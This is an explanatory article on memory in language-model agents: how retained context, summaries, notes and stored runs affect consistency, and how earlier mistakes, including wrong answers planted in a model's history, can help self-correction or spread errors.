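# Memory in language-model agents: how retained context affects consistency and self-correction

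## How a language-model agent remembers

A language-model agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the task ends. The model generates text, and ordinary software carries out actions such as searching the web, editing files or booking a meeting. An agent's memory is any information from earlier in the task, or from earlier tasks, that can affect what the model generates next. Engineers add memory to help the agent behave consistently and learn from its mistakes, which is difficult because a memory of past work also contains those mistakes.

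### A model call keeps nothing

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and calls don't change them. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes the service as stateless by default, so the developer's software sends the full conversation again with every request. OpenAI likewise tells developers that each request is "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it. The model still needs the earlier text each time, and OpenAI charges for it as input.

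One example is a small calendar agent from Anthropic's *Tutorial* on building agents. The model has two tools, which are functions it can ask the software to run. One lists the events on a given day, and the other creates an event. The user asks the agent to look at Monday, March 30, 2026, and book a one-hour planning session that avoids any conflict.

| Step | Text the software sends | Text the model generates |
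|---|---|---|
| 1 | Descriptions of the two tools; the user's request | A call to `list_calendar_events` for 2026-03-30 |
| 2 | Everything from step 1; the model's first call; its result, one event titled "Existing meeting" from 14:00 to 15:00 | A call to `create_calendar_event` for 10:00 to 11:00 |
| 3 | Everything from step 2; the model's second call; its result, event `evt_123` with status "created" | A message telling the user about the 2pm meeting and the new session at 10am |

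The 2pm meeting appears in the last message only because the software sent the listing a second time. Without the listing, the model would have seen the booking but had no record of why the session was scheduled for the morning. The software can also send messages the model never wrote. According to Anthropic's guide, developers can write earlier messages that are attributed to Claude. An experimenter can therefore put a wrong answer in the history and observe how the model responds.

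When an agent resends its whole history with every call, the amount of text it sends grows quickly. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call sends about 100,000, and the hundred calls together send about five million. The context is all the text the model receives for one call, and the context window is the most that a call can hold, including the model's output. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives sizes of 200,000 to one million tokens, depending on the model, and compares the window to working memory. It also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context fills, so a history that fits may still be too long to use well.

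The contents of the history vary from model to model. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer. By default, Anthropic's service keeps that reasoning in the context for its newer large models and removes it for older ones. The same agent code can therefore give one model its earlier reasoning and another only its earlier conclusions.

### Short-term and long-term memory

Everything in the calendar example is short-term memory, which an agent carries from step to step within one run (one attempt at a task). Long-term memory is what remains after a run ends and can enter a later one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, begins each session with a fresh context window. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, knowledge carries over between sessions in two ways, through instruction files that a person writes and through notes that the model writes from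 the user's corrections and preferences. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey, describes a debugging assistant that works on one codebase without long-term memory. Every Monday it explores the same directories again and retries the fix that broke the build on Friday.

Du describes memory as a cycle of writing, managing and reading, and puts it in two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

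Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the agent receives an input x, such as a message or a tool result. The function R retrieves the parts of the memory M that are relevant to x. The model π then chooses an action a based on x, the retrieved material and the current goals g. Then the function U updates M using a, the environment's response o and any score or reward r. In the calendar agent, R simply returns the whole memory, and U appends the latest call and its result. An agent that runs for days needs U to do much more. Du's list includes summarizing, removing duplicates, ranking records by importance, resolving contradictions and deleting.

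Fixed rules can manage an agent's memory, for instance by summarizing after a set number of turns or deleting records after a set number of days. Du considers such rules predictable and easy to debug, but insensitive to context. The model can instead manage the memory itself by calling memory functions as tools, but how well this works depends on how well the model follows instructions. Engineers can also train the model to manage memory, but this is expensive.

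An agent's actions determine what is written to its memory, and its memory affects its later actions, so a single bad entry can do damage for many steps. Errors can also arise after an entry is written. A summary may drop a correction and keep the claim it corrected, and a search may return a record that is out of date.

### The forms that memory takes

Agents keep their past in several forms, and designers often combine them.

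| Form | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every action, result and answer in order, errors included | Space in the context window, and the prominence of any one detail |
| Summary | The gist, in a fraction of the space | Rare details, and more of them with each new summary |
| Notes file | Whatever the model or a person chose to record, in a form people can read and edit | Whatever nobody wrote down |
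| Database of stored runs | Past runs in large numbers and in detail | Often the causal links between records |
| Lessons inferred from runs | A rule or skill that may apply to new tasks | The particulars that show where the rule came from and where it fails |
| Changed model weights | Knowledge and habits that take up no context | A record of where each item came from, and any cheap way to correct it |

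It is easy to underestimate how much a summary leaves out, because each summary reads well on its own. Du describes an agent that handles 50 exchanges a day and summarizes as it goes. After a week, 350 exchanges have passed through at least three rounds of compression. A first-day instruction never to call the production database directly may survive one round, but rare, important details like this tend to be gone by the third. Du therefore recommends also keeping the raw records outside the context.

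A notes file is useful only if someone writes the note at the right time. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model can ask to view, create, edit, rename and delete files, and the developer's software carries out each operation. The tool comes with an instruction to assume that the context might vanish at any moment, along with any progress the model has not recorded. The notes are stored outside the model, so when a later session opens one, its text enters the context as a tool result, just as the calendar listing did.

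Databases of stored runs support different kinds of queries. Many represent each record as a vector, a list of numbers, so that records with similar meanings have similar vectors. Du observes that such a store scales to millions of records and can find the most similar one, but cannot be used to determine what caused what. A relational database can return every failure of a given service in the last seven days, but only if someone designed the tables for that kind of query beforehand.

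Memory stored by changing the model's weights differs from the other forms because it doesn't have to re-enter the context. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey that compares agent memory with human memory, describes the drawbacks. The weights encode knowledge as probabilities, without exact records of facts. Updating them takes a lot of computation, and new training can erase what the model learned before.

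MemGPT, which Packer and colleagues published in 2023, was an early system that combined several forms of memory. They took the idea from operating systems, which move data between a small, fast memory and a large, slow one. Du describes MemGPT as treating the context window as main memory and adding two larger tiers outside it, a searchable database and an archive indexed by vectors. The model calls functions to save text to the outer tiers and search them.

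The division into short-term and long-term memory reveals little about these differences, and recent surveys find it too coarse. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead classify memory along three axes. The first, form, separates text and similar discrete units from weights and from the model's internal numerical states. The second, function, separates factual memory (what is the case), experiential memory (how to solve problems) and working memory (the material of the current task). The third covers how memory is formed, changed and retrieved. They add that short-term and long-term memory need not be separate components, since a single store can serve as both, depending on when the agent writes to it and reads from it.

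Some working systems divide memory by function. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a system that copies factual memory directly from chats and files and updates it when the source changes. The system infers experiential memory from how the user works and refines it continuously. Working memory lasts for one session, after which the system moves the useful parts to permanent storage. Someone can check a factual entry for errors against its source, but an inference about the user's habits has no source to compare it with, so it has to be tested in use.

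Other surveys classify memory differently. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, arrange it by how far the agent has processed its past runs. The agent first stores runs as they happened, then evaluates and corrects them, then draws general rules from many of them. Liang and colleagues separate know-how from conceptual knowledge, and memory within a run from memory across runs. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) looks at the model's architecture and classifies memory by how it is represented, how it is updated and how long it persists. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) contrasts schemes based on what a memory contains with schemes based on the operations it supports, and suggests that when a problem has twenty competing solutions, none of them yet works decisively well. The same may be true of the classifications. Most of them still distinguish memories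 by time, though under other names, and this is useful because where an error must be removed depends on whether it came from the present run or an earlier one.

### Three senses of consistency

Consistency has no agreed meaning either. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 in *Consistency in Language Models* and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. Three senses matter for an agent with memory.

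One kind of consistency is treating like cases alike. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tests this by rewording questions without changing their meaning. Rewording changed whether the answer was right or wrong for up to 23% of the questions, even though the experimenters had removed randomness from the model's word choice.

Consistency may also mean that an agent does not contradict its own earlier statements. For example, a calendar agent is inconsistent if it reports a free afternoon at one step and a 2pm meeting at the next. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) attributes such contradictions to the model's generating each output independently of its past assertions. That explanation fits separate calls that share no text. When the software includes the history in each call, the past assertions are part of the input, so a contradiction means that the model departed from a statement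 it had available, as it sometimes should because the statement was wrong.

Finally, consistency can mean that an agent gives the same result when someone repeats the run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the word only in this sense and treat rewording as a matter of "robustness". They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of customer service. They scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and averaged the scores over the tasks. A task scores 1 when all runs have the same outcome and 0 when exactly half succeed. Every model scored low, including models from mid-2026, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

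Under this formula, an agent can be consistent without being accurate. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36 on that task, while one that fails all five scores a perfect 1. Memory can make an agent fail consistently. Suppose the calendar agent mistakes a London time for a New York time on its first booking and saves that booking as a pattern for later ones. If a hundred bookings follow the pattern, each will be five hours off. The agent will still be consistent, because it has handled similar bookings the same way, contradicted nothing, and would get the same result if any run were repeated.

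In ordinary use, agents that act consistently tend to be more accurate. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required looking up several documents. Models were right 82 to 87% of the time on questions where they took at most two different sequences of actions over the ten runs, and 41 to 65% of the time where they took four or more. Part of that gap reflects the difficulty of the questions. Models were also often consistent when they were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 61% of its mistakes on questions where it acted consistently, compared with 25% for the less consistent Llama 3.1 70B. Automatic scoring probably inflates these figures somewhat, since about 30% of the consistent failures checked on the hardest questions were right answers in a different wording. Taking a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy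 by at most two percentage points. Mehta's explanation is that an early wrong action commits the agent to a wrong path, which a vote cannot correct when the other runs take it too.

Mehta kept the runs independent and points out that a database modified by earlier runs would break that independence. A shared long-term memory breaks it in the same way. If ten runs all read the same false note, their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence.

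### Correcting errors and spreading them

Self-correction means that an agent replaces its own wrong answer with a right one. An agent that revises freely will also turn right answers into wrong ones. Anthropic's calendar tutorial includes an example in which retained text lets the model correct itself. The user asks for a meeting with fifteen guests, but the calendar permits only ten, and the software includes the error message in the next call to the model. The model then explains the limit and offers to split the meeting in two. Without that message in its context, it would have no reason to do anything different.

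Error propagation is the opposite case, in which an earlier error causes later ones because the agent kept it and used it again. Repetition alone does not establish propagation, because a model that is bad at time zones will get them wrong even in two runs that share nothing. The test is to remove or correct the earlier error and see whether the later ones disappear. Propagation can go unnoticed for a long time. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* points out that later parts of a system act on fabricated information without any signal that it is false. Luo and colleagues report research in which letting a memory grow without restriction made agents perform worse, because errors spread within the store.

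The same retained text can help or harm, depending on how the model uses it. Suppose the calendar agent saves a line recording that the planning session was booked for 10am because the afternoon was taken. The next morning, the model can use the line as evidence that 10am is no longer free. It can also treat the line as an example to imitate, and put an unrelated meeting in the morning when nothing requires it. Luo and colleagues note that agents strongly tend to follow stored runs that succeeded, and warn that even corrected runs can mislead when the situation has changed slightly. If someone has since cancelled the afternoon meeting, or the listing was wrong to begin with, the line is a false premise, and the model may reason correctly from it to a bad booking. The central question about agent memory is what determines which of these uses the model makes of the line, since the text is the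 same in each case.

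## Showing the model its earlier answers

Labelling a series of texts is one of the simplest tasks in which a model can use its earlier answers. A researcher might want each of 600 tweets labelled civil or uncivil. The software can send each tweet in a separate call, so that no answer affects another, or it can include the tweets the model has already labelled and the labels it gave them. Because the tweets don't otherwise depend on each other, labelling is a good task for studying how a model uses its earlier answers.

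Social scientists who use language models to label text have nearly always sent each text in a separate call, so the model doesn't see its earlier answers. *Memory Is All You Need* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2025) lists 18 studies that all worked this way, then tests showing the model its earlier answers.

### An experiment on 1,200 texts

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera took two datasets that people had already labelled. One had 600 sentences from European party manifestos, of which human coders had judged 151 nostalgic. The other had 600 tweets about American and Canadian public officials, half of them civil and half uncivil. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 labelled each dataset ten times under each of four conditions:

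- The model received the instructions and one text, with no examples.
- The instructions also contained ten worked examples, each with the correct label and the reasoning behind it.
- The software included up to 200 of the model's most recent answers, along with the texts, but gave no sign of which answers were right.
- The model first labelled 120 texts, a fifth of the dataset. After each one, a message told it whether it was right and, if not, what the correct label was. The software then sent this whole exchange with each of the other 480 texts.

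They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high. For the label "nostalgic", precision is the share of the sentences the model called nostalgic that really were, and recall is the share of the truly nostalgic sentences that the model found. Accuracy would be misleading here because a model that never used the label "nostalgic" would be correct on about 75% of the manifesto sentences, even though its F1 for that label would be zero.

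The table gives the overall F1, which is the average of the two labels' scores, weighted by how common each label is. The standard deviation over the ten runs is in brackets.

| Task and model | No examples | Ten worked examples | Recent answers, no verdicts | 120 answers with verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nostalgia, GPT-4o | 0.789 (0.006) | 0.838 (0.006) | 0.869 (0.012) | 0.889 (0.009) |
| Nostalgia, Llama 3.1 | 0.736 (0.003) | 0.817 (0.004) | 0.859 (0.017) | 0.873 (0.011) |
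| Incivility, GPT-4o | 0.786 (0.011) | 0.816 (0.004) | 0.831 (0.006) | 0.829 (0.010) |
| Incivility, Llama 3.1 | 0.711 (0.005) | 0.792 (0.004) | 0.811 (0.008) | 0.842 (0.010) |

Showing the model its unverified earlier answers raised F1 in all four tests, by 0.015 to 0.042 over worked examples, a relative gain of about 2 to 5%. The abstract's figure of 5 to 25% also includes comparisons with using no examples. Adding verdicts raised F1 slightly more in three of the tests but gave no further gain for GPT-4o on tweets. One GPT-4o run over the tweets cost about $1 with worked examples and $14.52 with the recent answers.

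It is hard to tell how much the verdicts contributed. The history with verdicts is shorter, stops growing after 120 texts, and in effect contains the correct label for every text in it. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also tried the 120-text history without the feedback messages, and performance fell by 20 to 40% on average. They suggest this happened because long lists of examples tend to hurt performance, but the history of 200 unverified answers is also a long list of examples, and it improved performance.

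### Better scores, less repeatable

In every test, F1 varied more from run to run with unverified answers than with worked examples. For Llama on nostalgia, the standard deviation rose from 0.004 to 0.017. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest that memory makes a model's reasoning more consistent, but their figures are evidence against this if consistency means getting the same result from repeated runs. A likely reason is that the history, unlike the worked examples, differed between runs. The models chose their words with some randomness, so a few early labels differed, and later calls then included different earlier answers.

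Two runs can have the same F1 score and still label many texts differently, so the spread in F1 does not measure how often runs agree. Suppose two runs each mislabel 60 of the 600 tweets, with 30 false positives and 30 false negatives. Their F1 scores are the same whether they mislabel the same 60 tweets and agree on every label, or make errors that don't overlap and disagree on 120 tweets, a fifth of the dataset. Anyone who needs repeatable labels therefore has to compare runs text by text.

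Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found a similar divergence in a task with no right answers. They asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose amounts from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. Two models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, did this in three ways, with 30 runs of each: one amount per call, one amount per call with their earlier ratings in view, and all the amounts in a single prompt.

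Marks and Vollberg fitted a curve to each run in which the rating grows as the amount raised to a power ρ. When ρ is 1, sixty times the money gets sixty times the rating, and when ρ is 0.2, it gets a little over twice the rating. The fitted values of ρ were roughly 0.16 to 0.20 for amounts rated alone, 0.34 to 0.56 with earlier ratings in view, and 0.87 to 0.98 for amounts rated together. Seeing earlier ratings made the scale more proportional on average, but it also made the runs diverge, with some close to proportional and others barely distinguishing small amounts from large ones. When the model saw all the amounts at once, the runs settled on a few shared values of ρ. This suggests that the divergence comes from building up the comparison one answer at a time, rather than from comparing items in itself.

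### Why unverified answers can help

A model that sees only one tweet has to judge whether it is too rude without comparing it to others. Earlier tweets show the range of rudeness, so the model can adjust its threshold. GPT-4o's errors fit this explanation. With worked examples, it called an average of 96 civil tweets uncivil and missed 12 uncivil ones. With its earlier answers in view, the averages were 70 and 30. Total errors fell only from 108 to 100, but they were much better balanced because the model was less likely to call a tweet uncivil.

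For nostalgia, however, GPT-4o found about 21 more nostalgic sentences with its history than with worked examples and raised only about four more false alarms, as calculated from the published precision and recall. A lower threshold for labelling a sentence nostalgic would not explain this on its own. Sentences just below the threshold should be harder to judge than those above it, yet the extra labels were right more often than the labels given with worked examples. The history seems to have helped the model distinguish nostalgic sentences from the rest.

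Even answers of unknown quality can do this. The method in *Z-ICL* (2022) finds sentences similar to the one in question, labels them at random, and shows them to the model as examples. This worked about as well as using correctly labelled examples. The paper suggests that the model learns from the examples what kind of text to expect and which labels are possible, even when the labels are random.

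*Z-ICL* also reports a "copying effect", in which examples very similar to the new text strongly influence its label. The method builds its examples to reduce this effect, but a plain history of earlier answers does nothing to prevent it. If the model mislabelled a nearly identical tweet earlier, it may well repeat the mistake, making its labels consistent but wrong. *Demonstration Augmentation for Zero-shot In-context Learning* (2024) nevertheless reports that reusing a model's past predictions as examples, and deleting some when the store is full, worked better than prompts without examples and sometimes better than prompts with correct ones.

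A larger test with newer models found less benefit. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, put up to 1,000 tweets in one prompt and had the model return all the labels as a list. By the hundredth label, the model could see the other tweets and 99 of its own labels. In batches of up to 100, six of eight models stayed within two percentage points of their accuracy on single tweets. Topic classification was the only task in which accuracy rose with batch size for several models, and Pipal and colleagues suggest that the other tweets helped the models tell the categories apart. The prompts already contained two examples of each label, which may have given the models most of what they could learn from the other tweets. The tweets were also shuffled only once and kept in that order, so the experiment cannot show whether a tweet's label depended on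 the tweets around it.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera leave the same question open, because they did not test item order separately. They also did not show the model earlier texts without the labels, which would have separated the benefit of seeing the range of texts from the influence of the model's own answers. And because they planted no errors in the history, we can't determine from their results how much a wrong label harms later ones.

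### Effects of order

If earlier answers shift a model's threshold, the label it gives a text may depend on which texts came before. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this by asking twelve models to judge, yes or no, whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. The models judged each item both alone and after 5 to 50 earlier judgments, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit built these histories from clear cases with correct verdicts, so they contained no errors that could mislead the models.

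Even so, the history changed a model's most common answer in 15.3% of comparisons. The average shift was about five percentage points. Relative to its variability, the shift was about twice as large for items where the model had been very uncertain as for items where it had always given the same answer. Fifty earlier judgments had about the same effect as five. When Temkit gave two of the models fifty factual questions and answers instead of judgments, the shift was much smaller, so longer context doesn't explain most of it.

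The direction of the history's effect is less clear. Temkit concludes that models follow the prevailing verdict and also drift toward "no". But by the paper's formula, the negative scores after mostly-"no" histories mean that "no" became less common. And when Temkit measured the probability of the first word in two small models' answers, "Yes" became more likely after both kinds of history. Another possibility is that models judge each item by contrast with earlier ones. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) describes a test in which models judge the same fairly relevant documents after either irrelevant or highly relevant ones. According to Temkit, models judged documents more strictly after seeing highly relevant ones.

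Temkit also had three models judge 21 items in one conversation, with their own answers as the history. When the clear "yes" items came first and the clear "no" items last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. Temkit attributes the rise to the models' own answers, but the correct answer also changed from "yes" to "no", so an unbiased model would have shown a similar rise. Overall, the answers in this order did not differ significantly from the models' answers to isolated items, but they did when Temkit mixed the items, which is the order it recommends to people who can't make a separate call for each one.

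In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 real student reading reports separately, then twice with its earlier grading in view, once in alphabetical order of file name and once in reverse. Both histories shifted the grades significantly and changed the ranking of the students. Agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of grades match perfectly apart from a constant shift. It was 0.53 between the two orders, and 0.37 and 0.51 between each order and separate grading. When the same model graded a larger set of reports separately more than once, agreement was never below 0.67.

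Zhou and colleagues also report that separate grading was better at finding weak work. It put 41.67% of the reports that teaching assistants had marked low into the model's bottom fifth, compared with 33.33% and 25% for the two orders. Those percentages fit five, four and three reports out of twelve, which is too few to show that history makes grading less accurate. The change in ranking is better supported, and it matters even if accuracy is unaffected, because a student's rank should not depend on a file name.

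Extra context seems to influence a model most when it is unsure, for better or worse. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave nine models definitions and examples to help them label toxic comments. These corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models had made without them. They corrected 51.8% of errors made with 60 to 70% confidence, but 20.8% of those made with confidence above 90%. Mistral Small's errors were the easiest to correct, but it was also the most likely to abandon right answers when given a definition that didn't fit the task. If earlier answers work in the same way, they will correct few confident mistakes and will change some right answers that the model was unsure of.

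For grading, moderation and other decisions about individual people, it is safer to judge each text in a separate call with the same fixed examples than to show the model its earlier answers. The examples give the model a standard to judge by, and identical texts get identical contexts regardless of their order. Including earlier answers is easier to justify when only the overall result matters, as in estimating the share of manifesto sentences that are nostalgic, and when tests on labelled data have shown that it helps.

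### Rewriting a short memory after each answer

A history of raw answers keeps growing, and an early mistake stays in it unchanged. Lu, Tamo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-RNN*, replace the history with a short text that the model rewrites after each prediction. The name refers to recurrent neural networks, an older type of model that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read. In this system the summary is in ordinary language. Each step has three operations:

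ŷₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

eₜ = g(ŷₜ, Rₜ)

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ, ŷₜ, eₜ)

The model f makes a prediction ŷ from the current memory h and the new input x. An evaluator g compares the prediction with a reference R, which is either the correct answer or a set of quality criteria, and writes feedback e. The model then rewrites the memory. It is instructed to change any belief the feedback contradicts, not just add a line. If the new memory is over its token limit, the model compresses it.

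One task is to predict the main diagnosis at each of a patient's hospital visits. Lu and colleagues trace the example of a patient with leukemia. At the fifth visit, the model predicts that the disease is in remission, but it has returned. After receiving feedback that the patient had come in for chemotherapy, the model writes into its memory that it should prioritize active disease over remission. This note is part of the context at the next visit.

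The other tasks are to predict the weather and the closing level of the S&P 500 share index. Lu and colleagues compared the method with three alternatives: no history, the full history, and a growing list of summaries that the model never revises. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| What the model sees | Correct main diagnosis | Acceptable weather prediction | Average error on the S&P 500 |
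|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 28.0% | 70.6% | 1.499 |
| Full history | 35.0% | 72.0% | 1.440 |
| Growing list of summaries | 43.4% | 73.4% | 1.309 |
| Rewritten memory, feedback from correct answers | 55.2% | 74.8% | 1.287 |
| Rewritten memory, feedback from a model | 30.8% | 72.0% | 1.545 |

With feedback based on correct answers, the rewritten memory did best on all three tasks, and by a wide margin on diagnosis. Access to the answers cannot explain its lead over the full-history prompt on diagnosis, because that prompt also contained the true diagnoses from earlier visits. Some of its advantage over no history may arise because the published prompt for the new method includes the current visit's physical examination and course of treatment, which the published prompt without history omits.

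Lu and colleagues also report that 54.8% of wrong diagnoses were followed by a right one at the next visit, and describe the memory as "self-healing". However, the next visit is a new case, and the method got between 34 and 64% of main diagnoses right across the ten models tested. A right answer would therefore follow a wrong one about half the time even if the model had learned nothing from the mistake. A better test would compare the same visits with and without the feedback.

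The last row of the table matters most for agents because they often have no correct answers to learn from. When another model wrote the feedback from general guidelines, the rewritten memory was no better than the full history on any task, and on share prices it was worse than no history at all. Each prediction also takes extra calls for the feedback and the rewriting. Lu and colleagues warn that if the evaluator repeatedly makes the same kind of error, the model can write it into its memory as a lesson and carry it into later predictions.

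## How one mistake leads to others in the same run

The steps of an agent's run usually depend on each other more closely than those of a task like labeling tweets, where a wrong label does not change the next tweet. If a calendar agent misreads a date at step 2, it may check the wrong day at step 3 and send invitations for the wrong day at step 4, even if it makes no new mistake at either step. A mistake in the history may also make the model more likely to make new mistakes that don't follow from the old one.

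### If errors were independent

Suppose that each step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. The probability of completing H steps without a mistake is then p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. Setting this equal to a success rate s and solving for H gives the number of steps that the agent completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

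For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or 69 steps.

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Making errors ten times rarer lets an agent go about ten times further. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains on short tests can be worth more than they seem. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test with single questions, but it increases the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing without error from 69 to 693.

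In real runs, an agent can get further than this baseline if it repairs its mistakes, but it will do worse after its first mistake if its mistakes cause others.

### Planting errors in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the user sends one word and the model adds that word's value to a running total. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7.

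Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Under the formula, its average success rate was at most about 95.5% per turn.

Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy, which counts a turn as right if the model adds the new value correctly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Only new errors lower this measure. It fell as the runs went on, which could be because the context was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes.

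To separate these causes, they replaced the model's answers in the history with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, any decline since the first turn had to come from length. Any further decline as the share of wrong answers rose had to come from the errors, because the length stayed the same.

Both causes mattered, but model size affected them differently. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so size had largely solved the problem of length. Their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of planted errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it has the same origin as a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Training teaches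 a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

Self-conditioning cannot explain a run's first mistake, because until then the history contains none, so something else must explain why Qwen3-32B made one so soon. When Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately, models could look up values or add two numbers almost perfectly over long runs. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to keep a running total, and they did worse still when they also had to look up the values. Self-conditioning affects what happens after the first mistake, so it matters most for agents that could still recover.

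### When mistakes raise the error rate

A simple calculation shows how strong this feedback could be. It is an illustration and is not fitted to data. Suppose the probability of an error at each step is

a + b × (the share of steps so far that were wrong)

Here a is the error rate when no earlier step was wrong, and b is how much higher that rate would be if every earlier step had been wrong. Over a very long run, the error rate settles at a value e that satisfies e = a + be, so e = a/(1 − b). With a = 0.02, the long-run error rate is 4% when b is 0.5 and 20% when b is 0.9.

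The same assumptions give the expected share of errors in shorter runs:

| b | First 100 steps | First 1,000 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 20% |

Strong feedback therefore takes many steps to have its full effect, and a test of 100 steps would miss more than half of it. The averages also hide large differences between runs. When b is 0.9, a single mistake in the first ten steps raises the error probability at the next step from 2% to 11%, while a run without mistakes stays at 2%. Half of all runs get through the first 34 steps without a mistake, whatever the value of b. After that, runs of the same task can differ widely depending on when their first mistakes came.

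### Models that reason before answering

Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3's thinking models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for why earlier mistakes affect thinking models less. One is that reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers, makes it less inclined to simply continue the text in front of it. The other is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. The model didn't need its earlier totals because the history contained every word the user had sent, so it could work out the total from those. If the second explanation is right, thinking models will be less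 well protected on tasks where they have to use their earlier work.

Gemma 3 models became less accurate as Sinha and colleagues planted more errors, even when the models reasoned step by step. Telling the Gemma models to recheck the previous total at every turn helped at first, but the checking filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The same instructions barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

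Later experiments show that thinking models are not generally immune. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave them competition problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. These are unweighted averages over problems from four mathematics contests:

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
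|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

The strongest models lost only two or three percentage points, but Qwen3-32B lost 16, even though it belongs to the family that resisted planted errors in the running sum. A model told to check a wrong solution has to read it closely, whereas the thinking models could ignore their old totals. This difference favors Sinha and colleagues' second explanation, although the tasks differ in other ways too. The wrong solutions came from a small group of open models, so most models were reading another model's mistakes. Each contest contributed only 10 to 21 problems, which Cheng and colleagues chose because those open models solved them only some of the time.

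Seeing a wrong solution influenced how the models approached a problem as well as whether they solved it. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Cheng and colleagues represented each attempt as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Attempts after a model saw a wrong solution were closer to that solution than attempts made without it, even when the model was told in the prompt that the solution was wrong.

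In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues asked a model a question, inserted a wrong answer as if the model had given it, and asked again without indicating that the answer was wrong. Some tests repeated the wrong answer up to ten times. Five wrong answers reduced accuracy on coding problems by an average of 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For three small open models on multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 10 to 42% after one wrong answer and by 24 to 62% after five.

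Much of this was copying. Nam and colleagues picked the planted wrong answers at random, so the model often would not have chosen them itself. In a test of seven small models on four-option science questions, between 65 and 94% of the models' mistakes repeated the planted answer after five repetitions, compared with the 33% expected from choosing among the three wrong options at random. In the running sum, the right total usually changes at each turn, so copying an old answer doesn't produce a plausible new one. Nam and colleagues' design may also exaggerate the effect, since a user who keeps asking the same question without objecting to the answer gives the model some reason to repeat it.

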